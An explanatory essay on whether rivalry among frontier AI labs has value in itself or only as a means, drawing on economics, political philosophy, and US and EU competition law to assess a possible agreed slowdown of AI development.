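# Is competition among AI labs a goal in itself, or only a means to better products and safety?

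## What it means to call competition a means or an end

Competition among AI labs is the rivalry between companies that build AI models and want the same customers, engineers, computer chips and investors. The most important of these companies are the frontier labs, whose models are at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Ergen and Kohl (2020), in *Rival views of economic competition*, report that across many countries a clear majority of people who answered the World Values Survey leaned towards calling competition in general "good" rather than "harmful". That answer doesn't show why they favour it. They may like low prices and new products, or they may think a world of rivals is better than a world with one giant, whatever the prices.

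For most goods, nobody needs to settle whether competition is a means or an end. The question has begun to matter for AI because the September 2026 call to slow AI development would have labs agree to slow down together, deliberately giving up some competition. If competition is only a means, the only loss is whatever products, prices and protection it would have brought. If it is also an end, having less competition is itself a further loss, even when the agreement works perfectly.

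Imagine two AI markets, one with five labs and the other with one. Buyers in both pay the same prices for models of the same quality, and the models are equally safe. Someone who has no preference between the markets values competition only for its results. Someone who prefers the market with five labs may value competition as an end, or may only want protection in case the single lab later abuses its position. It can be hard to tell which, partly because people use "competition" to mean at least three things: the rivalry itself, the freedom to enter the market, and the absence of a dominant firm.

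### Rivalry, free entry and the absence of a dominant firm

The oldest meaning of competition in economics is a race. Salvadori and Signorino (2012), in *Competition*, trace this meaning through Adam Smith, for whom competition was an activity in which sellers cut prices to get rid of stock and buyers outbid each other when stock runs short. In Smith's example of a town's grocery trade, two grocers will sell more cheaply than one, and twenty more cheaply still, with less chance of a secret deal to raise the price. Friedrich Hayek later added that such a race reveals facts about what buyers want and what producers can do that would otherwise stay unknown.

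Later economists turned from what firms do to how many there are and how large. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot showed in 1838 why numbers matter. Write D for the amount the whole market buys, Dₖ for the amount that seller k supplies, p for the price and c for the cost of making one more unit. The seller earns the most where

Dₖ + (p − c) · dD/dp = 0.

Buyers take less as the price rises, so dD/dp is negative, and the margin p − c grows with the seller's own output. A lone lab supplies the whole market, while each of five equal labs supplies a fifth of it and, at the same point on the demand curve, would have a fifth of the margin. When every seller's share is negligible, the margin vanishes and the price equals the cost, as in the textbook model of perfect competition. Salvadori and Signorino, following the historian Paul McNulty, point out that each firm in this model takes the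 price as given, so no firm ever undercuts another, and a market without dominant firms can therefore lack rivalry in Smith's sense.

Competition can also mean freedom to enter a market. In *Contestable Markets*, Baumol (1982) described a market in which entry is free and exit costs nothing. If the incumbent makes an unusual profit, an outsider can enter, undercut it, collect the gains and leave. The threat of this holds profits down to the normal rate, even with a single seller, so the one-lab market in the thought experiment might count as fully competitive. Baumol warned that real markets are rarely, if ever, like this, and Stiglitz (1987) thought the theory had limited validity in most parts of a modern economy. Frontier AI also looks like a poor fit, because an entrant must be able to recover its costs when it leaves. A lab can resell its chips, but it can hardly recover the cost of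 months of computing spent on an unsuccessful model.

The number of labs, the rivalry between them and the freedom to start a new one can vary independently, so a choice between five labs and one has to hold some of these fixed. If the five labs have a legal monopoly as a group, while anyone may challenge the single lab, a person who values the liberty to start a company should prefer the market with one lab. If the five labs quietly agree on everything, a person who values rivalry gains nothing from there being five. In the plain version of the test, therefore, the five labs compete and the rules of entry are the same in both markets.

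The differences also affect policy. When a large firm slashes its prices, two economists may judge it differently even though both say they are defending competition. One who measures competition by the number of firms may see an attempt to drive out the small ones, while one who thinks of competition as a race sees a firm competing as it should.

### Final value, instrumental value and insurance

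A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Many things have both. Althorpe (2025), in *Community through market competition*, remarks that competition is what makes board games fun, whereas the usual defence of market competition is that it lowers prices and encourages innovation. But a chess player can love the contest and also play better because of it, and someone can consistently value market competition in both ways too.

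Philosophers often say "intrinsic" where "final" would be more exact. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) distinguishes intrinsic value, which depends only on what a thing is like in itself, from final value, which is value for its own sake and can depend on the thing's relation to something else. The paper's example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which her admirers may value because it was hers, even if they have no use for it. Similarly, a person may value a market of five AI labs because no company in it dominates the public. That reason concerns the labs' relation to everyone else, but the person may still value competition as an end.

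Valuing competition as an end also doesn't require valuing it above everything else. Andriychuk, in *The Dialectics of Competition Law*, argues that the competitive process matters apart from the wealth it creates, but still proposes first asking what a practice does to competition and then weighing the answer against society's other interests. Someone who holds competition to be an end could therefore accept a slowdown of AI development. They would regard the lost competition as bad in itself but might judge the slowdown worth it.

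To rule out insurance as a motive for wanting competition, we can stipulate that prices, quality and safety will stay equal for good, and that everyone knows it. This guarantee could hold in two ways, which give different results. Either the owners of the single lab are decent people who will never abuse their position, though nothing would stop them, or the law prevents them from abusing it.

Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, gives a reason to object even to decent owners. Taylor builds on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another when it is able to interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". On this view, the power is wrong even if its holder never uses it. Taylor's main example is a town with one employer, much like Butte, Montana, in the days of the Anaconda Copper Mining Company. Such an employer might pay more than it had to,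 but Taylor calls that discretionary charity and thinks it adds insult to injury, because the workers have nowhere else to go and the company could cut their wages whenever it liked. If there were only one AI lab, its customers would be in a similar position, however well it treated them.

Taylor ultimately values competition as a means to freedom from domination, which has no market price. The article defends competitive markets for the same reason it defends the rule of law, which is that both protect people from arbitrary interference. This differs from valuing competition as insurance against a future event, because Taylor's complaint would stand even if everyone were certain that the abuse would never come.

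Taylor's position differs from the remaining one when the law reliably prevents the single lab from acting at will. The lab's customers then no longer depend on its goodwill. They may now depend on the regulator's, however, and Taylor worries that a state strong enough to police every such relation could itself become a source of domination. The clearest example of someone who sees competition as an end is a person who is sure that neither the lab nor the regulator can misuse its power, and who still wants five labs.

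A follower of Hayek would object to the thought experiment on the grounds that no one could know the two markets were equal, because without rivals there is no way to find out how good or cheap the single lab's models might have been. People who try to imagine the equality may still doubt it without noticing, and so report a preference that is really about quality. They may also have come to treat a means as an end out of habit. Ergen and Kohl describe an old worry in sociology, found in Georg Simmel among others, that people caught up in competition forget what it was for and care only about winning. The choice between five labs and one can therefore reveal what a person values, but it takes a separate argument to establish whether they are right to value it.

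### Buyers, users and everyone else

Consumer welfare is what buyers gain from a market through price, quality, choice and innovation. If a small accounting firm pays half as much for a model that reads invoices because two labs want its business, consumer welfare has gone up. Robert Bork, the American legal scholar whom Andriychuk quotes, defined competition, for antitrust law, as any state of affairs in which a court could not raise consumer welfare by decree. If no court could improve on either market in the thought experiment, both are equally competitive by that definition, and a person who prefers five labs on grounds of competition is confused. Andriychuk objects that the definition leaves competition with no meaning of its own. The objection seems right on the question of means and ends, because a definition cannot show that nobody values the process apart from its results.

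Safety is harder to fit under consumer welfare because it covers two groups of people. User safety is protection from harm to the person or firm using the product, as when a patient takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice. Third-party harm falls on people who neither sell nor buy the product. For example, a thief who uses an AI model to write software that locks a hospital's computers can harm patients who had no dealings with the lab.

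Economists treat harm to third parties as an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on others and that the actor does not count. A lab that publishes a method for catching deceptive behaviour in AI models creates a beneficial externality, because its rivals and the public gain without paying. Both kinds weaken the standard case for markets, which relies on a theorem that market outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) explains that this theorem assumes there are no external effects on third parties. Ronald Coase pointed out that the people affected could in theory bargain with the firm, but in practice bargaining among many parties is slow and expensive, and the possible victims of a misused AI model may number in the millions and not know they are at risk.

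A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot can switch to another, which gives a lab that wants to keep its customers some reason to care. The people in the hospital are not customers, so they can't put pressure on the lab by leaving. In the choice between five labs and one, "equally safe" therefore has to mean equally safe for both users and bystanders. Somebody who picks the single lab because five hurried ones would endanger the public is predicting how real markets would behave, perhaps correctly, rather than answering the thought experiment, which assumes equal safety.

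### The market in late 2026

The real market is much closer to five labs than to one. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53 votes in a hundred, so buyers would often struggle to tell the top four apart.

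The lead also changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of ability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023 and that no later model has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That count predates the releases of autumn 2026. Among the models Epoch AI had scored by June 2026, OpenAI's best scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Rankings depend on the measure, though. xAI ranked second in the Arena in March, but a model it released in April scored only about 149 on Epoch AI's index.

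The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Several come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI also reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in that time, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

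The labs compete vigorously and none dominates in ability, although rankings of ability do not measure market share or profits. It is doubtful that newcomers can enter on equal terms. Baumol required that they have no disadvantage in technique or perceived quality, and a four-month lag is a disadvantage in a market where the median leader stays on top for seven weeks. Even so, a lone frontier lab that raised its prices steeply would probably lose some buyers to downloadable models.

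### Four views

People who argue about competition among AI labs hold roughly four views. One is that competition is valuable in itself, so five labs are better than one even when no buyer benefits. Another, a legal view, is that lawmakers have already chosen competition, so courts must protect it without asking whether it does good in the case at hand. A judge could hold this view without personally caring whether the market had five labs or one.

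Others value competition as a means, because they think it gives buyers better and safer products and keeps any one lab from dominating. They prefer five labs because they doubt that price, quality and safety would stay equal for long. Their opponents also treat competition as a means, but think it fails where a disaster caused by one lab would harm all the labs and the public. They also doubt that the equality would last, but expect the market with five labs to be more dangerous.

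## The view that competition has value in itself

Most of the reasons people give for liking competition are about its results, so they can't support the view that it has value in itself. Ergen and Kohl drew on 1,117 works, most of them written between the French Revolution and the Second World War, and grouped the moral arguments about competition into six disputes. They asked only whether to have rivalry at all, not what counts as fair conduct between rivals. The table gives both sides of each dispute. The last column, which is not from their work, applies each dispute to the choice between five labs and one.

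| What is in dispute | For competition | Against competition | Better market if results are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Firms work harder, invent more and make what people want | Firms waste effort on advertising and duplicated work | Neither |
| Social order | No firm gathers enough power to spill over into politics | Rivalry dissolves the ties that hold a society together | Five, if dispersed power is itself part of a good order |
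| Distribution | Scattered buyers gain and merit earns its reward | The winners become monopolists | Neither |
| Freedom | People act on their own plans | Everyone must keep up, and winning becomes the only purpose | Perhaps five |
| Character | Rivalry brings out energy and creativity | The least scrupulous firm sets the standard | Perhaps five, for the people who run them |
| Harm | Rivals consent and mean no harm | Rivals damage one another to get ahead | Perhaps one |

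The case that competition has value in itself rests mostly on freedom and dispersed power. The argument that competition is good for people's character adds a little support. The economist Frank Knight looked for a justification of business rivalry in people's wish to create and achieve, but conceded that in the economy of the 1920s only a winning minority could satisfy that wish. Competition among five frontier labs offers that satisfaction to a few founders and researchers, and it's hard to see why the public should give up much for their sake.

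### Andriychuk's comparison with elections and free speech

The fullest defence of competition as an end comes from the legal scholar Oles Andriychuk. *Rediscovering the Spirit of Competition* (Andriychuk, 2010) divides theories of competition law into "utilitarian" and "deontological" ones. Andriychuk applies "utilitarian" to anyone who judges competition by an outside goal, such as low prices, innovation or the success of a country's biggest firms, whereas philosophers usually reserve the word for the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. A deontological theory protects competition as a matter of principle, as most people think the law should protect a fair trial even when everybody knows who did it.

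Andriychuk objects that the utilitarian theories make competition disposable. If welfare is the only goal, officials should drop competition as soon as they find something that produces more welfare. The American judge Richard Posner, whom Andriychuk quotes, accepted this. Posner imagined a market so small that one firm could produce far more cheaply than several, so that even its monopoly price would be lower than the price rivals would charge. He thought the law should tolerate such a monopoly and even encourage it. The example is plausible for AI, since five labs each pay to train a similar model and a single lab would pay once.

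Andriychuk argues that something of value would be lost in Posner's market even though every buyer gained, and compares markets with politics and culture to explain why. Parties compete for votes, speakers for listeners and firms for customers. No democracy appoints the most effective party without an election or permits only the most useful opinions, and none abolishes elections because the last one produced a bad government. Andriychuk sees no reason why competition in markets alone should have to be justified by its efficiency. An earlier article, *Does Competition Matter?* (Andriychuk, 2009), defends all three kinds of competition on the ground of freedom, arguing that economic competition deserves protection because it is the way to run an economy "most compatible with freedom".

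If competition has value in itself, protecting it may mean giving up other benefits. Andriychuk calls competition a "luxury product", because authoritarian countries have grown rich with rather little of it. On this view, any real value will sometimes be inefficient to uphold. A value that always served people's interests would need no protection, because they would follow it anyway. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same point about rights, arguing that a country can't boast of respecting them unless it gives something up to do so. The law should therefore be able to protect competition even when doing so harms consumers, though Andriychuk doesn't think it should always do so.

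Andriychuk also proposes changing Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that bring enough economic or technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the gain. Andriychuk would also exempt agreements that restrict competition in one respect and strengthen it in another. North American sports leagues are the model. They fix prices and shut out new clubs, and the existing clubs compete harder as a result. In AI, two small labs that pooled their chips to challenge a leader might qualify, even if no buyer gained. A pact among all the frontier labs to slow down would not qualify, because it would not strengthen competition in any respect, so its defenders would have to justify it on safety grounds.

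The complaint about disposability won't persuade anyone who thinks that only results matter. Andriychuk reports that Bork saw "no point in" preserving rivalry for its own sake. Markets are also only partly like elections. An election gives each adult one vote and lets citizens dismiss the people who rule them. Customers' influence depends on how much they spend, so a bank has more say than a student, and a hospital patient whom a criminal harms with an AI model has no say at all. People may value elections in themselves because voters have an equal say, and that reason wouldn't apply to markets.

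Andriychuk also describes competition as a choice liberal societies have made over a long history. That shows they value it, but not that they are right to. Even so, the theory passes the test of five labs or one, since Andriychuk would see a loss in the market with one lab even if nobody was worse off. But competition seems to get most of its value in this theory from freedom. If rivalry between labs expressed nobody's freedom, Andriychuk would probably no longer want it.

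### Hayek, Sen and Brandeis

Andriychuk builds on two schools that understand this freedom differently. Austrian-school economists such as Hayek stress an entrepreneur's right to enjoy success earned through skill, and they tolerate a monopoly won this way. The ordoliberals, a German school shaped by the cartels of the 1920s and the dictatorship that followed, stress the right to enter a market and want a strong state to protect it. An ordoliberal has a principled reason to prefer five labs to one, while an Austrian-school economist might accept a single lab that had beaten four rivals fairly. According to Ergen and Kohl, European ordoliberals have opposed rules that would let industries become more concentrated, even where concentration would raise welfare.

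Hayek's own best-known argument is about results. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture published in English as Hayek (2002), compares markets with races and examinations. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win, and likewise the use of competition "can only be justified by our not knowing" the facts it reveals. If a planner did know them, Hayek said, competition would be a highly wasteful way of adjusting to them. He granted that its costs are considerable even in the real world, and asked only that critics compare it with what other available methods could achieve rather than with perfection.

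This is an instrumental argument, and in the test it favours the single lab. Once everybody knows that price, quality and safety will always stay equal, five labs can discover nothing more about them, and the cost of running all five is waste. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, also reads Hayek as claiming that competition is the most effective means of using scattered knowledge and creating more.

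Hayek supported competition because he thought the history of civilisation showed that it does good overall. People mistake this for an argument of principle because he insisted elsewhere that freedom isn't freedom if we grant it only where we already know it will do good, and because he thought nobody could check the benefits of competition case by case, since nobody knows what it ought to have found. But someone can support competition for its overall benefits without demanding proof in each case.

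The economist Amartya Sen comes closer to treating market freedom as an end. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen imagines two societies in which a person makes the same things, earns the same income and buys the same goods, but by choice in the first and on a dictator's orders in the second. Sen thinks people have good reason to prefer the first, because the freedom to exchange things with others matters apart from what the exchange produces. The choice between five labs and one is very similar, with the single lab in the place of the dictator.

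But a single lab differs from a planner in an important way. In the plain version of the test, the rules of entry and trade are the same in both markets. Customers of the single lab may buy from it, refuse it or start a rival, so they are as free to transact as they would be with five labs. Sen's argument would apply directly if the government had banned the other four.

A better reason to want five labs comes from Sen's remark that fasting differs from starving, even if both people eat equally little, because the person fasting could have eaten. In the same way, using a model after turning down four others is different from using the only one there is. This is an argument that competition has value in itself, but its weight depends on how much the options differ. When buyers can barely tell the leading models apart, a fifth adds little to their freedom.

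In the United States, the claim that dispersed private power is part of a free society goes back to Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939. In 1933 he dissented when the court struck down part of a Florida tax that fell more heavily on chain stores than on independent ones. He argued that Floridians might reasonably believe the chains were concentrating wealth and power and turning independent shopkeepers into clerks. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand held, in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, that the antitrust laws were partly meant to preserve an industry of small units "for its own sake and in spite of possible cost" (quoted in Andriychuk).

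Brandeis's followers may fear that large firms will buy political influence, as the ordoliberals thought German cartels had done before 1933. Competition would then be a form of protection, and this reason for wanting it would disappear if the law reliably prevented any abuse. Or they may mean that a country where many people run their own affairs is freer, whether or not anyone would have abused the power. This second claim would hold even if the law prevented abuse, and it resembles Taylor's objection to depending on a powerful company's goodwill. But it gives only modest support for having five labs rather than one, because a frontier lab is nothing like an independent shop, and someone who shares Brandeis's ideal would probably find five giants almost as troubling as one.

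### Europe's argument over competition as an aim

The European Union has argued publicly over whether competition is a means or an end. Its old treaty listed a system of undistorted competition among the Community's activities, and a draft constitution of 2004 would have made free and undistorted competition one of the Union's objectives. French and Dutch voters rejected the draft in 2005. The Lisbon Treaty, which replaced the draft and took effect in December 2009, lists the internal market as an objective but leaves undistorted competition to an attached text, Protocol 27.

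The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, presented the change as a victory and asked what competition as an ideology and a dogma had ever done for Europe. According to the legal scholar Josef Drexl, whom Andriychuk quotes, the drafters seem to have dropped the reference by accident, and France resisted restoring it only after people noticed. The legal effect was small because a protocol is as binding as the treaty it belongs to, and Andriychuk calls the move a symbolic gesture at most.

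In 2007 Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, also said that free competition "is not an end in itself – it is a means to an end" (quoted in Andriychuk, 2009, *Can We Protect Competition Without Protecting Consumers?*).

The EU's highest court seemed to disagree two years later, in 2009. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline had charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines they meant to export than for those they sold in Spain. A lower court held that to treat this pricing as a restriction of competition, the European Commission had to show that it left consumers worse off, not merely that it limited trade between countries. The higher court rejected that requirement. It said the competition rules protect the structure of the market as well as competitors and consumers, and thereby protect "competition as such".

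Andriychuk takes the judgment as partial support for the deontological view, but the support is weaker than it appears. A police officer can fine a speeding driver without showing that anyone was hurt, even though the speed limit exists to prevent injuries. Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the court, had explained the phrase similarly in 2006. She wrote that the law protects competition as such and thereby protects consumers indirectly, because damage to competition gives reason to fear damage to consumers. On her reading, the phrase concerns what the Commission must prove, so the judges could all agree with Kroes about why the rule exists.

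### The moral costs of rivalry

If rivalry can be good in itself, it can presumably be bad in itself too. In *Pitting People Against Each Other*, Hussain (2020) argues that rivalry is sometimes bad in itself, and that scarcity is not what makes it so. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney. A hospital could draw lots or have them play a tennis match for it. The kidney is equally scarce in both cases, but only the match gives each patient a way to live by defeating the other.

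Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior professors. At first, each will get a permanent post if her work is good enough, and each has an even chance. The department then merges the two posts into one, although it could afford both, and promises it to whichever professor does better. Each still has an even chance, but now every paper one publishes makes the other less likely to get the post, and each has a strong reason not to care about that.

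Hussain argues that the second scheme is worse in a way that other values can't explain. It would still be worse if the two professors were such good friends that no ill feeling arose. It isn't unfair either, since it judges both on their work. To rule out equality, Hussain compares two other schemes that have the same chance of both professors succeeding and the same chance of both failing, and still finds the competitive one worse. He concludes that the department is at fault for giving colleagues powerful reasons to disregard each other when they ought to share in each other's hopes.

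Hussain objects to the reasons that the rules of competition create, whatever the players intend. Defenders of competition often reply that business rivals want profit and don't intend to hurt anyone. This doesn't answer his objection, because he agrees that a tennis player needs only to return the ball.

A more promising reply is that the fault is unavoidable. In *Hussain on the Market*, a response to a later book by Hussain, Heath (2025) argues that if every workable alternative to markets shares a fault, criticizing markets for it is only a lament about the human condition. Heath thinks the faults the book finds in markets come from letting many people make their own decisions, which any economy Hussain would accept must also do. This reply has less force against the 2020 article, where workable alternatives exist. For example, the department can keep two posts, and California's 1960 plan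 for higher education offered a community-college place to any adult resident who could benefit, regardless of how well other students did.

The number of rivals may also matter. Kendall, in *The more the merrier*, calculates that four competitors can each feel some solidarity with the others, and that among around a hundred the solidarity is almost complete. If this is right, the kidney match and the physics department, with only two rivals each, are the worst cases of competition, and the objection would be weaker against Hussain's other main target, a labour market in which all citizens must compete for jobs to get health care.

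Hussain's objection applies to citizens and colleagues, and companies such as Google and OpenAI don't owe each other the same concern. Hussain criticizes only arrangements that people can't easily leave and that control goods they badly need, and accepts markets as long as society limits how much losers can lose and what winners can buy. Drissen's *Putting Yourself on the Line* likewise argues that the harms of competition, such as emotional strain and the opportunities people give up, matter more or less depending on the stakes and scope of the contest. In the test, then, Hussain's argument gives at most a slight reason to prefer the single lab, and even that is doubtful, because researchers inside one lab can also compete for promotions.

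Hussain is much stricter when lives are at stake, holding that no society may set up an inescapable contest that gives people serious reasons to disregard each other's survival. A Roman emperor would do this by putting two men in an arena and letting only one leave. AI labs aren't in that position, since losing doesn't threaten the lives of their staff. But the same reasoning seems to apply if each lab's best chance of winning is to ignore a danger to strangers. Hussain doesn't extend the argument this far, but it would be odd to forbid contests that make rivals careless of each other's lives while allowing the same carelessness towards everyone else.

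### How much the value could weigh against a risk to life

Andriychuk would compare competition to free speech, which does harm and still keeps its claim to protection. This would be a reply to the objection that a process seems to lose that claim if it reliably harms people. In 1977 the US Supreme Court upheld the right of a Nazi party to march in Skokie, a town where Holocaust survivors lived. Democracies do ban some speech and some parties, but they treat this as giving up a little of one value to save another. Andriychuk wants competition treated the same way, as a value that still counts even when others outweigh it.

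On another view, competition has final value only under certain conditions. A boxing match between two willing adults may be worth staging for its own sake, but probably not if spectators often get hit. This view seems better where competition's value comes from freedom, because the freedom to trade doesn't normally include endangering people who haven't agreed to the risk. A customer exercises that freedom by knowingly choosing a cheaper, less reliable model, but hospital patients harmed by a criminal's use of the model never agreed to that risk. So the final value of competition may carry some weight against user safety, but almost none against harm to third parties.

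Even if competition always has some value in itself, that value can't count for very much against a serious danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having five labs instead of one adds one chance in a thousand each year of an accident that kills a million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Someone who kept the five labs purely for the sake of competition would have to accept those deaths without any improvement in price, quality or choice of features. Sen values market freedom for itself but would not give it that kind of priority. He objected to theories that put property and exchange above everything else because a famine can kill vast numbers of people without violating anyone's right to own or trade.

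People have accepted terrible losses to win or keep free elections, and if competition among labs were as valuable as elections, it might justify heavy losses too. But those people would otherwise have had no free elections at all, whereas a slowdown would leave much of the competition among labs in place. The economist Phedon Nicolaides, in a passage Andriychuk quotes, observed that firms compete in many dimensions and that limiting one of them need not weaken competition overall. Labs that agreed to limit how fast their models grew more capable could still compete on price, reliability and service.

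Any value competition has in itself would be a stronger reason to oppose a permanent merger of all the frontier labs into one, especially if the merger were meant to address a small or speculative danger. If a temporary limit on competition addressed a serious danger, that value would be a reason to keep the limit narrow and end it when the danger passed, but a poor reason to refuse it.

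## The view that the law must protect competition without asking whether it does good

Many lawyers think courts should protect competition as if it were an end in itself, even though lawmakers chose it as a means. A school treats a ban on phones in exams the same way. The ban is a means to honest marks, but the school makes no exception for a pupil who says her phone holds only pictures of her dog. She may be telling the truth, but teachers can't search every phone, and the cheats would argue hardest for an exception.

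This view rests on doubts about both judges and firms. Judges rarely know how an industry would have developed under different rules, and almost any group of colluding sellers can claim a public benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that rival firms defend 100 agreements in court as good for the public, and that ten of them are. A judge who is right seven times out of ten will approve seven of the good agreements and 27 of the 90 bad ones. If a bad agreement does as much harm as a good one does good, the public would be better off if the judge rejected all 100. Firms will also notice that the defence sometimes works, and make more bad agreements. If the number of bad agreements rises to 300, the same judge will approve 90 of them.

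With the same figures, hearing each case becomes worthwhile in the first version if a good agreement does about four times as much good as a bad one does harm, and in the second if it does about thirteen times as much. An agreement that prevented a catastrophe would easily exceed either threshold. Judges' mistakes are therefore a good reason for a flat rule in most industries, but a weaker reason in one where a few agreements might prevent enormous harm.

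A further argument, which doesn't depend on the figures, is that elected lawmakers, rather than judges or firms, should decide whether a country gives up competition in an industry. The US Supreme Court used this argument in 1972 against Topco, a group of small supermarket chains that had divided up the territories where each could sell their shared brand. The chains said the arrangement helped them compete with bigger ones, and they may have been right. The court ruled against them anyway, because only Congress could sacrifice competition in one part of the economy to get more of it in another.

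### The engineers who refused to compete on price

The best-known statement of this view is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to submit competitive bids. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and experience before the two could discuss the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could start again with someone else, but could never get prices from several engineers at once. The Justice Department sued in 1972.

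The society admitted that its rule restricted price competition, but argued that the rule protected safety. It said that an engineer who wins a job with a very low bid may spend too little time on the design or the inspections, and people may die if a bridge collapses as a result. The trial judge rejected this defence without deciding whether the rule made any bridge safer, and the Supreme Court held that he was right not to decide that question.

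Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the opinion that Congress had judged that competition would bring better goods and services as well as lower prices, because buyers who are free to compare offers will consider quality and safety along with cost. He allowed that there might be exceptions but held that they made no difference, because the policy of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". The court therefore explained the law by describing competition as a means to better results, but applied the law as if competition were an end in itself.

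Stevens also pointed out that the engineers' argument would apply to cars, medicines, food and aircraft parts, which can kill people if badly made, and that an exception for every dangerous product would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that thought it was special could ask Congress for an exemption. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes the court's description of the safety defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Act, and thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

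The court's reasoning about safety works well for the client who will own the bridge, but less well for the driver who crosses it, because the driver never compares bids. The usual reply is that other laws protect bystanders. This was largely true for engineers, since states licensed them and cities enforced building codes. It's less true of AI. According to Felstead, Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Refusing the safety defence therefore leaves bystanders less protected in AI than it did in engineering, although this doesn't show that a private agreement would protect them well.

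The engineers' ban was also too broad. It covered simple jobs as well as difficult ones, and expert clients as well as inexperienced ones, which suggests that they wanted to protect fees at least as much as the public. But the court didn't base its decision on that, and it would have had the same objection to a better-designed ban. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that this ban was unlawful but was uneasy about how far the court went, because he thought a profession might need some ethical rules that noticeably reduced competition.

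Later decisions have mostly followed the stricter approach. In 1990 the court condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more, even though higher pay might have improved their clients' defence. In 2021 colleges argued that their limits on athletes' benefits served social goals, and the court refused to give college sports special treatment for that reason.

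### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw ordinary business, because a miller who promises a sack of flour to one baker can no longer sell it to another. Courts have therefore long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

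Most agreements fall under the rule of reason, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes as an inquiry into whether an agreement's benefits to competition outweigh the harm. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in some market. The firms can respond by showing a benefit, such as a new product that neither could have made alone. The plaintiff can then try to show that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

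A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Rivals may not fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and executives can go to prison for them. The per se rule saves time and gives firms clear warning, but courts applying it will sometimes condemn an agreement that did no harm.

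Courts occasionally make allowances for an unusual industry. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered American colleges' limits on how many of their football games could be shown on television. The limits plainly restricted output, but a sports league can't exist unless its clubs agree on some things, so the court applied the rule of reason. The colleges still lost, because they didn't need this limit in order to play football.

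Under the rule of reason, a court hears more evidence about competition than under the per se rule, but the engineers' case still excludes the argument that competition is itself the problem. Labs therefore couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competing hard is dangerous. They could argue that a common test helps buyers compare how reliable models are, which makes the labs compete harder on reliability. User safety can count in this way as part of the quality buyers pay for, but third-party harm is much harder to fit into this kind of argument.

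Felstead is a little more hopeful, suggesting that a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently than the engineers' ban because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mainly on people outside any transaction. That is possible, but the engineers' bridges could also kill people outside the transaction, and Stevens expressly said that danger to the public did not change the analysis.

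### The wider room in European law

European judges can ask whether competition does good, a question American judges refuse to ask. Article 101 of the EU treaty still begins with a strict ban, and its list of forbidden agreements includes those that limit "technical development", a description that fits a pact to slow AI fairly well. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better.

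To qualify for the treaty's exemption, Article 101(3), an agreement must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the gain, contain only indispensable restrictions, and not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The firms must prove that it meets all four conditions.

A January 2000 decision on washing machines shows how much the exemption can allow. Manufacturers with nearly the whole European market had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. This removed cheap machines from the shops, so some buyers would pay more. The Commission approved the agreement, partly because buyers would save on electricity and partly because everyone would benefit from less pollution. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

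An agreement by labs to hold back any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would resemble the washing machine agreement, because it would remove a class of products and most of the benefit would go to the public. Since 2023 the Commission's guidelines have allowed such collective benefits to count if the buyers in the market largely overlap with the group that benefits or are part of it. AI customers would easily meet this condition, because an epidemic would threaten them along with everybody else. Quantifying the danger would be harder than measuring how much electricity a washing machine uses, because nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

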